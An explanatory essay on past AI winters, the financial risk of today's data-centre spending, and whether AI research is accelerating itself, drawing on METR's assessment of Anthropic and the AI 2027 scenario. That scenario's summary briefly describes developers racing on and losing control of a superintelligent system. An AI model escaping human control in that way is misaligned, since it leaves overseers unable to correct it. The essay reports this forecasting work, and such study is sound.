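Early neural networks had a mathematical limit. The simplest kind, the perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that it cannot compute "exclusive or", which means answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $\theta$, it would have to satisfy:

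$$w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta, \qquad \theta \ge 0$$

The first two conditions make the sum of the weights greater than $2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, the sum is also greater than $\theta$. This contradicts the third condition, and more computing power cannot change that.

A network with a middle layer can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One middle unit turns on if at least one input is on, another turns on if both are, and the output unit turns on only if the first unit is on and the second is off. However, an effective way to train middle layers became widely known only in the 1980s, and by then most researchers had moved on from neural networks.

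The rival approach, which used logic to search for a sequence of steps towards a goal, ran into the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at each step, there are 10 billion possible ten-step plans. A computer 1,000 times faster can search only three steps further in the same time.

The mathematician James Lighthill singled out this obstacle after Britain's Science Research Council asked him for an outsider's view of the field. In his survey, published with other scientists' comments in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), he found that general methods had disappointed and that programs worked only when their designers had built in detailed knowledge of one subject. Yet respected scientists were still writing to him that all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s. Herb Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1960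 that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation within much less than 25 years.

Lighthill supported practical automation and computer models of the brain, but not the ambitious robot research meant to connect them. The council cut its funding for AI, and British academic confidence in the field took almost a decade to recover. According to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, the council had commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from a laboratory in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress passed a law in 1973 that barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), from funding work without a direct military purpose. The law came from worries about military influence on universities, so not every cut reflected a judgment about AI.

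The same article questions whether the 1970s were a winter at all. Membership of the main American association's AI group nearly tripled, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership doesn't measure progress, but growth that fast is hard to reconcile with a collapse of the field. The cuts hit machine translation, British AI and a few elite American laboratories much harder than the field as a whole.

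### The expert systems boom

Programs seemed to work only when they contained detailed knowledge, so engineers tried to supply more of it. They interviewed specialists and turned their answers into "if–then" rules for an expert system, a program meant to make the same decisions as the specialist. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter of the idea, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

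XCON, the showpiece expert system, started with 480 rules and worked out the parts and layout for each computer ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports DEC's claim that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985, investment in expert systems had reached around $1 billion a year, according to estimates in *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026).

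The technical obstacle was upkeep. Expert systems could not learn, and they became unreliable near the limits of what their rules covered, so people had to keep revising the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, which was good value for DEC, but a company with the same team and a tenth of DEC's savings would have lost money. Most customers also struggled to find or train people with the right skills.

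Many systems also automated too little of the job. Senator points out that a program that diagnosed diseases did not save doctors much work, because diagnosis is a small part of what they do. Software companies made matters worse by selling "shells", expert systems without the rules, even though gathering the knowledge for the rules was the main expense. In 1987 and 1988, all four leading American start-ups lost money and cut staff.

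### The crash of 1987

Some researchers had foreseen trouble. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years, in which military self-driving vehicles and Japan's big computer project failed, start-ups collapsed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the term AI. Most of this happened, though not all of it within five years.

The best-documented collapse was in hardware. Most AI researchers wrote programs in Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers, so several companies sold workstations built specially for it. The market was worth $200 million in 1986, and Symbolics had 58% of it, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999). Some buyers bought the machines out of excitement and didn't know what to do with them.

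Then general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun became good enough to run Lisp at a much lower price. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Lisp Machines Inc., a rival of Symbolics, filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Symbolics lost more than $25 million on sales of $104 million that financial year, according to a magazine article reposted to an online forum in *Re: Symbolics stock* (Horton, 1988). Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993.

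This crash is weak evidence about AI's abilities, because Lisp programs could do the same things on cheaper machines. It shows that AI companies can fail because computing improves.

DARPA's disappointment was more directly about the technology. It launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 on the assumption that existing expert systems, vision and language programs would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Hardware improved, but most of the projects disappointed. At the end of 1987 the agency gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle. It moved its computer research towards fast numerical calculation.

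### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge, using many processors at once. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). Feigenbaum used the prospect of Japanese dominance to campaign for more American spending, and Britain and Europe started their own programmes.

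By June 1992 Japan's Fifth Generation project had missed many of its goals and the computer industry had moved in another direction, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The government offered the software free to anyone. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992) wrote that the project had reached its technological goals and shown that its approach was practical, but had not shown that it was better than the alternatives. He partly blamed the artificial setting in which researchers had developed the applications, away from people who needed them.

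Both accounts can be true, because a machine can work as designed even if nobody wants to buy it. Japan paid for the full ten years, so a sudden funding cut did not cause the failure.

### What survived the winters?

Expert systems became a feature of other software. Oracle and other companies built rule-processing into their databases, and a few specialist firms found lasting customers. One was Gensym, whose founders left Lisp Machines Inc. in 1986 to build expert systems for controlling industrial processes. By 1999 it had more than 250 employees and annual revenue of $35 million. Phillips reports that people in the industry stopped calling a program AI once it succeeded.

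Expert systems are the closest precedent for AI becoming a set of specialised tools. They stayed specialised because each new subject required another round of interviews and rule-writing, so a system for configuring computers was no help in diagnosing infections. That work is now largely unnecessary, because a language model learns about both subjects from the same training data. Language models could still end up as one component among many, which is the gentle outcome Senator hopes for. But a component can still be widely used. Relational databases, which also came out of research laboratories and reached the market at about the same time as expert systems, became standard in almost every large organisation.

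The collapse in AI's reputation probably delayed some technical progress, but it didn't stop all of it. A leading AI textbook of 1983 dismissed neural networks in two sentences, and researchers who kept working on them often called their field machine learning or pattern recognition. These methods improved for decades with little public attention, until a breakthrough in computer vision in 2012 made them the centre of AI. Speech recognition also progressed well under DARPA while other projects were failing.

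### Could it happen again?

| | First winter | Second winter | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users | Almost none | Companies and laboratories | Companies and individuals |
| Main source of money | A few government agencies | Companies, investors and governments | Mostly private |
| Effect of more computing power | Slightly longer searches | The same rules, run faster | Better models |
| Generality | Toy problems and selected text | One subject per system | Many subjects per model |

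Today's AI differs most clearly from earlier systems in how it benefits from computing power. A faster computer did not add to XCON's knowledge, whereas scaling laws describe how models improve with more compute and data, even if the returns diminish. Lighthill listed theorem proving among the fields that the combinatorial explosion had defeated, but a mathematician working with Claude has now proved the Riemann hypothesis. The number of possible proofs is as vast as ever, but a trained model can recognise promising steps and ignore most of the others. Lighthill was right that the methods of 1972 could not overcome this obstacle, but later methods could.

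Generality also makes the technology less likely to fail completely. A company whose expert system disappointed had no other use for it, but a model that gives poor legal advice may still write good software. Success in a demonstration can still be a poor guide to ordinary work, however. OpenAI's agents do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's tests, much as the translation programs of the 1960s did worse on real articles than on selected sentences. But the agents are already useful, while the translation programs took more time than they saved.

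Paying customers are only limited reassurance that AI won't stall again, because Symbolics had them too. Senator cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. These companies resemble the firms that bought Lisp machines without a clear purpose, and they can easily cancel a failed pilot. But OpenAI's products alone have more than a billion weekly users, and regular use, even by people who pay nothing, is better evidence of demand than a one-off purchase.

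Past funding cuts are a mixed guide to whether AI will stall again. ARPA reportedly once spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, so a change in American law could seriously damage the field. No single government committee has that much power over AI's funding now. Private money is harder for any one official to cut off, but it can leave quickly, as it did in the 1980s. Business at the Lisp machine companies was brisk until late 1986, and by the following spring one of them was bankrupt. In 2024, corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion, more than 80 times the 1985 estimate for expert systems after adjusting for inflation.

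## Would a financial crash stop AI progress?

A financial crash would probably slow AI progress for several years without stopping it. A crash is a real risk because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres that need far more revenue than AI earns today. But the chips would still exist afterwards, and researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of them.

### The argument for a bust

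The argument has four steps:

1. Companies are spending so much on AI that only far more capable systems could earn the money back.
2. They increasingly pay with debt, and through deals in which suppliers finance their own customers.
3. If progress or demand disappoints, investors and lenders will pull out of many companies at once.
4. Without new money, developers can't afford larger training runs, so progress stalls too.

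David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, made the best-known case for the first step. He wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* in October 2025 that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments companies were proposing for the coming decade. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.) Companies were then discussing data centres that would draw 100 or even 250 gigawatts, while Cahn thought progress was tapering off.

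The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests what could trigger the third step. In *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), he warns that AI could run into an unforeseen difficulty, and that a crash could follow because investors expect steady advances. Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that Bengio thinks such a stall is unlikely.

Gary Marcus expects poor returns even if people use AI heavily. He thinks the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, could face the competition, high costs and thin margins that airlines do (Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). Cahn made the same comparison for Sequoia Capital in 2024. He argued that a railway often has a monopoly on its route, whereas anyone with enough money can buy chips and rent them out by the hour.

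Progress sped up in 2026, which weakened part of Cahn's case. He now accepts that AI coding offers a clearer way to earn back the cost of data centres, but his estimate of the revenue they need has kept rising.

### How much revenue does the spending need?

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

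| Year | Capital spending | As a share of the US economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The totals include some warehouses and offices, and some construction outside the United States. Even so, 2.4% is well above the roughly 1.5% peak of the late-1990s telecoms boom.

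*AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) estimates that customers would have to pay about $1.5 trillion to justify the 2026 spending on data centres, and about $3 trillion to justify all the spending since ChatGPT's release. It doubles the 2026 spending to get the required revenue because only half of what customers pay would cover the data centres. The other half would go to the cloud company and the AI company as their margin.

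Those totals cover the equipment's whole life. If it earns money for five years, $3 trillion is $600 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $118 billion a year at their latest pace, or a fifth of that. The true gap is smaller, because other companies sell AI too and some of the chips improve advertising and search, whose earnings aren't labeled as AI revenue. The gap is still large and will grow with each year's spending.

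Closing the gap may not take AGI. At roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, a common estimate, 100 gigawatts of data centres would cost $5 trillion. By Cahn's rule, they would need $10 trillion in revenue, or $2 trillion a year for five years. That is about 4% of the world's annual wage bill, which a reader's comment on Cahn's post puts at about $55 trillion. The 250-gigawatt plans would need revenue equal to about 9%. "Nothing short of AGI" is too strong for the 100-gigawatt case, though both would require AI to be far more useful to businesses than it is now.

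Wachter and Wachter also set a lower threshold than Cahn. In their model, the investment expected through 2027 makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold, which would add a total of around 5 percentage points to American economic growth by 2030. But the model assumes that companies invest rationally, so it can show what executives must believe to spend this much, not whether they are right. Wachter and Wachter warn that the five firms risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match the investment.

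### Debt and circular deals

Hyperscalers are on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, about 40% of the five companies' forecast capital spending, according to a Bank of England report covered in Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reports that this is more than twice what hyperscalers issued in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

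Bonds are only part of what hyperscalers owe. A hyperscaler can promise to rent a data centre for many years, and another company can borrow against that promise to build it. The hyperscaler owes the rent whether or not AI earns enough to cover it, but the promise may not appear as debt in its accounts. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) puts hyperscalers' exposure at more than $4 trillion, including such commitments.

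The Bank calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that stress in one part is increasingly likely to spread. Evans (2025) describes two circular deals. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to install 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's chips. AMD, a rival chipmaker, gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 10% of AMD in a deal for up to 6 gigawatts of chips.

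Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has yet paid for any AI. If customers later buy the AI, the deal was an ordinary way to help a buyer get started, but otherwise the chipmaker loses both its investment and its future sales.

Alphabet and Amazon are in a similar position with Anthropic, because they own shares in it and sell it computing power. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reports that Amazon's stake added $9.5 billion to its pretax profit in the third quarter of 2025. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would have to write off such gains and would also lose one of its biggest customers.

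A crash could start while the models are still improving. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, concluded that the value of AI shares depends on companies finishing their data centres, continuing to get finance, and selling AI to the wider economy quickly enough. Interest rates also matter, and the Bank raised its rate in October for the first time in more than three years.

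In one week in November, companies on the Nasdaq, an American stock exchange with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in value and then recovered part of it. World Journal reports that the Bank saw little effect on other markets. A larger fall could do more damage, because hedge funds that had borrowed to buy shares might have to sell government bonds and other assets to cover their losses.

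### Can Anthropic and OpenAI pay their bills?

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue at the latest pace | $68 billion (third quarter times four) | $50 billion (end of November) |
| Latest growth | 47% in the third quarter | about zero in October and November |
| Funds at the end of September | $132 billion | over $130 billion |
| Computing commitments up to about 2030 | $448 billion | about $750 billion |

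Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the company had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. These notes rise in value as the company does, so the net loss is a poor sign of financial trouble.

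The commitments are a better test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts them at $895 billion, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. A year of revenue at the third-quarter pace would nearly cover that if Anthropic had no other costs. Payments then average almost $120 billion a year until December 2030, so revenue would have to grow by about 75% to match them. It grew by 47% in a single quarter, so Anthropic could plausibly reach that level by the end of 2027 even if growth slowed sharply.

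Investors have been willing to fund AI companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest share offering on record. The shares fell below the offer price at one point but were 45% above it by 3 December, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

OpenAI is more exposed. Its $750 billion of commitments come to about $185 billion a year if spread evenly over four years, or 3.7 times its current revenue. That revenue has barely changed since September and is nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. People familiar with the matter blame GPT-6.2's weak debut. OpenAI has also cut the size and target valuation of its latest funding round, although investors still valued it at $1.25 trillion.

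Two months of flat sales are limited evidence, and OpenAI's sales had surged after it released GPT-6 in September. But the flat months show how quickly one disappointing model can hurt revenue. Oracle and Nvidia rely on OpenAI as a major customer, so if it failed to pay, the losses would spread.

### The case against a bust

Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than even the company's optimistic forecast. In November 2025, it expected revenue of up to $70 billion in 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Banks on Increased AI Demand for 28% Growth Jump*. Less than a year later, its annualized revenue was almost that high.

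The growth comes from many customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers brought Anthropic at least $100,000 each over 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Some customers are probably start-ups that would cut back if their investors withdrew, but Anthropic says demand still exceeds the computing power it can supply.

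The AI100 panel's verdict that AI is "not yet paying its way" seems to conflict with this. Constantin explains that the panel looked for AI's effects in national statistics and companies' returns and did not find them. Both can be true for a while, because AI companies can sell a great deal to customers who are still experimenting. If those customers never benefit, many of them will eventually stop paying. The panel also noted that Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025, so a crash would lose money for many people who never bought AI shares directly.

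Falling prices also widen the market. Stanford HAI found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Sellers' revenue grows only if use rises by a larger factor than prices fall. If a price falls tenfold and use rises only fivefold, revenue halves. So far the leading companies have protected their revenue by selling better models, so their business depends on continued progress.

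The largest buyers of chips also have other profits to spend. Landymore reports that in January 2026 the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued that AI spending was affordable because the oil and gas industry invests about $600 billion a year. The five companies' spending has since passed that figure and is using up their spare cash. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* reports that Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after investment, may fall from $73 billion to about $8 billion in 2026. Oracle's capital spending is 174% of the cash its operations bring in, according to LightSource (2026).

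Alphabet could restore its cash flow by building less, but Oracle has to keep borrowing to finish what it has started. Fernholz (2026) notes in *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?* that the biggest hyperscalers expect their free cash flow to rise sharply in 2028. If it doesn't, their shareholders will have a strong reason to demand spending cuts.

### What happened after the railway and telecoms crashes?

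British railway investment peaked in 1847 at around 7% of the country's output, about twice the share of American output estimated for AI investment in 2027. Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. But the rail network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1844 to more than 6,000 in 1850. Over the next decade, passenger journeys rose from about 70 million a year to 160 million.

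The telecoms crash of 2000 to 2002 was part of the dot-com crash, in which the Nasdaq index fell 76% and investors lost more than $5 trillion, according to Duke University. The index did not regain its peak until 2015. Global Crossing, a cable company once worth nearly $50 billion, went bankrupt in January 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought control of it for $250 million. But its cables still worked, and the number of internet users rose from about 400 million in 2000 to a billion in 2005.

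Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* explains that the economist Carlota Perez sees a recurring pattern in which speculators pay for more infrastructure than is financially wise, many lose their money in a crash, and other people then build businesses on what is left.

AI data centres would stay useful for less time than railways or cables, which can work for decades. The analyst Paul Kedrosky, quoted by Willison (2025), calls them "short-lived, asset-intensive facilities" that need frequent new hardware. If the computing that new chips deliver per dollar grows 1.5 times each year, it will be more than seven times higher after five years. The old chips would still be useful soon after a crash, but few people would want them by the early 2030s.

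On the other hand, telecoms companies had built far ahead of demand. By most estimates, less than 5% of the fibre in the United States carried any traffic in 2002, whereas Anthropic can't get enough chips.

Both crashes are better evidence about whether people keep using a technology than about whether it keeps improving. The internet spread after 2002, but research on the equipment behind it suffered. Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, shrank from more than 150,000 employees in 1999 to about 35,000 in 2003, partly because it spun off divisions.

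### How would a crash slow AI progress?

AI companies would probably cut training first, because serving customers brings in money immediately. They would then cancel data centres, though most of the lost capacity would not have opened for about two years. Chipmakers would postpone factories in response. Cahn (2025) points out in *AI in 2026* that TSMC was already cautious, having raised its investment by only 10% since 2022 while its revenue grew by 50%. A crash would make it more cautious, so chips could stay scarce for years after AI companies recovered.

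In the telecoms crash, American carriers cut their capital spending by about half. The same cut in spending on AI chips would slow the growth of the world's AI computing power but not stop it. The stock of computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so about 70% of it is less than a year old. If companies spent half as much the next year, and each dollar bought 1.5 times as much computing power, they would add about 50% to the stock, so it would grow about 1.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold.

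The time *t*, in years, that training compute needs to grow tenfold depends on its yearly growth factor, *g*:

$$t = \frac{\log 10}{\log g}$$

A tenfold increase in training compute takes 1.7 years if compute grows by a factor of four each year, but 5.7 years if it grows by a factor of 1.5. At the slower rate, a training run planned for mid-2028 would be delayed until 2032.

Better methods would make up for part of that. By the 80,000 Hours estimate, they make each unit of compute about three times as effective every year. The last column of this table counts both compute and methods:

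| Case | Growth in training compute | Gain from methods | Time for tenfold compute | Time for tenfold effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 4 times | 3 times | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| Spending on chips halves | 1.5 times | 3 times | 5.7 years | 1.5 years |
| Research also runs at half speed | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 5.7 years | 2.5 years |
| Training compute stops growing, research at half speed | 1 times | 1.7 times | never | 4.3 years |

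The second row is probably too optimistic, because some researchers would lose their jobs and the rest would have less compute for experiments. In the last row, progress runs at about a fifth of its recent pace, which would feel like a plateau to many users.

A crash would also hurt some developers much more than others. Google could fall back on its advertising profits, while OpenAI might have to sell itself or give up training frontier models. In *Understanding the AI Bubble*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng says he thinks infrastructure for training could be in a bubble, but that AI applications still get too little investment. If he is right, a crash could hurt the development of more capable models more than the use of AI.

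### What would carry on regardless?

By July 2026, the five big spenders had committed $2.5 trillion to AI infrastructure and had already spent half of it, according to *The biggest bet in history*. If a data centre's owner went bankrupt, the new owner would have good reason to keep it running. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $500 million a year to run, and its chips last five years. The original owner needs $2.5 billion a year to break even. Someone who buys it out of bankruptcy for $2 billion needs only $900 million a year, so they could break even renting out the chips at about a third of the price. Trains still run through the Channel Tunnel, which needed rescue financing twice, according to *AI's double bubble trouble* from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences.

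Cheap computing would help universities, start-ups and any developer that still had cash. Companies that could no longer afford larger training runs would also have more reason to look for efficient methods, which already account for much of Anthropic's recent progress.

Governments would keep funding some AI research, but on a much smaller scale. The US government requested about $3 billion for civilian AI research in 2025, less than 1% of what the five companies spent on equipment and buildings that year. Even the Apollo programme cost only about $300 billion in today's money over more than a decade.

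A government could do more by guaranteeing private loans. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, once suggested this might be necessary. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. That risk and competition with China give any administration a motive to step in, but voters who dislike data centres may object to rescuing the companies that own them.

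A crash might help some lines of research. Cahn argued in 2025 that the rush to scale language models was drawing talent out of PhD programmes and rewarding work that produces results within three years. If AGI needs a new idea that takes ten years to develop, researchers who left failing companies for universities might be more likely to find it, though they would have far less compute to test it.

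## Could AI speed up its own development?

AI is already speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic, whose models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. AI assistance is probably the main reason. A takeoff would also require each gain to make the next one come sooner, without extra chips or staff. Estimates from public data put this feedback at between a tenth and a little over half of the strength needed for a takeoff, but it appears to be growing.

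### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known story of a takeoff is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its own models for AI research. By early 2026, coding agents make its algorithms improve 50% faster. In March 2027 it has a model that programs better than any person, and running many fast copies of it makes algorithms improve four times as fast. By September, a model that outclasses human researchers makes a year of progress every week. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost everything, follows within months. Depending on which of the story's two endings you read, the developers either slow down and keep control or race on and lose it.

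In December 2025 the group published a new forecasting model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its old one, mainly because the group expected smaller gains from AI before that point. Thomas Kwa of METR then built a simpler, eight-parameter version that predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. But Naam reports that the people behind AI 2040, a related project, still expect a future roughly like the one in *AI 2027* and say events are following it more closely than they had expected.

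### From writing code to choosing experiments

In the feedback loop, better AI adds to a company's research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on software because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas a better chip can take years to reach a data centre.

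Coding was the first part of AI development to change. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This rise overstates the effect on AI progress, because programming is only part of research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineers are only some of the staff, staff need compute for experiments, and part of AI progress comes from bigger training runs rather than better methods.

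Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, reaches a higher figure. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024, and Kwa argues that this more than doubled each researcher's output. Under one standard economic formula, if coding makes up a third of the job, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. The argument depends on AI writing code as good and as concise as people's, and others at METR disagree with it.

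Choosing what to work on is harder to automate than running experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. Even so, Chan and colleagues report that the share of research work Claude completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Naam points out that Anthropic's chart shows no tasks that AI completed entirely on its own.

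Full automation would greatly enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model writes about 500,000 tokens to do one day of a researcher's work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level models would cost no more to run than today's.

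### When would the loop run away?

A huge workforce would not guarantee ever-faster progress, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether acceleration would be "self-sustaining", meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even if human labour and training compute stopped growing. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any feedback and others only for full automation.

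Economists summarise the contest between more researchers and harder discoveries in one number, *r*. It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software quality. Each doubling of quality then needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so:

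$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, so twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much research, so twice as many researchers take 35% longer. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time as the one before.

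The table starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues take from recent gains in training efficiency.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Sixth doubling takes | All six doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 20 months | 64 months |
| 1 | the same | 4.5 months | 27 months |
| 1.07 | 0.96 times | 3.6 months | 24 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2.5 months | 21 months |
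| 2 | 0.71 times | 24 days | 13 months |

Progress eventually keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. For the first couple of years, though, an *r* of 1.2 produces almost the same progress as an *r* of 1. With an *r* of 2, software would become 64 times better in little more than a year.

If *r* stayed at any value above 1, infinitely many doublings would happen in a finite time, as under the OECD's accelerating rule. That is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect frictions to slow such growth into an S-curve well before it becomes infinite, but say nobody knows when the slowdown would begin.

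### What is *r* for AI research?

Most published estimates are a little above 1, with wide margins of error. Ho and Whitfill, cited by Chan and colleagues, found central values of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, uses an estimate of about 1.25, based on several kinds of software, including computer chess. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that returns may be high enough for runaway growth but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

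*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses newer data. It mainly measures how fast the compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls, because lower compute needs let a company run more AI researchers. This efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while AI companies' staff grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth rate by that of the second gives an *r* of about 1.07.

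The result depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for training that range from 1.5-fold a year at small scale to tenfold for the whole process. With the same growth in staff, *r* would be about 0.5 at 1.5-fold, 1.3 at threefold and 2.7 at tenfold. Progress would fade if *r* were 0.5 and explode if it were 2.7.

The estimates may also be biased, in either direction. Compute grew quickly throughout the period they cover, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from extra chips, which would make *r* too high. Most estimates leave out improvements after pretraining, which would make *r* too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting authors on published papers, and it is hard to know which authors to include.

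Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at Ho and Whitfill's levels after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, AI would be progressing ten times as fast within about 17 months. They assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery 2.6-fold, although they also warn that extra researchers tend to duplicate one another's work. If the speed of discovery only doubled, with *r* still about 1.4, reaching the tenfold pace would take 23 months. That is still extremely fast, so the main doubt is whether *r* is really that high.

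### How much has AI sped up Anthropic?

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence that AI has started to speed up its own development. METR worked with the company for 11 weeks. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. If that is right, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without help from AI.

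The finding has several weaknesses, most of which METR points out itself:

- The underlying index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work.
- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would flatter the later pace.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of a report of about 100 pages.
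- METR's own team disagreed about some of the results, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. McCandlish also said AI is speeding up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

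Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. According to The Indian Express, those using the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and one person's productivity is not the same as the whole company's. The polls are also hard to reconcile with the measured pace, unless something else is holding back most of the productivity gain.

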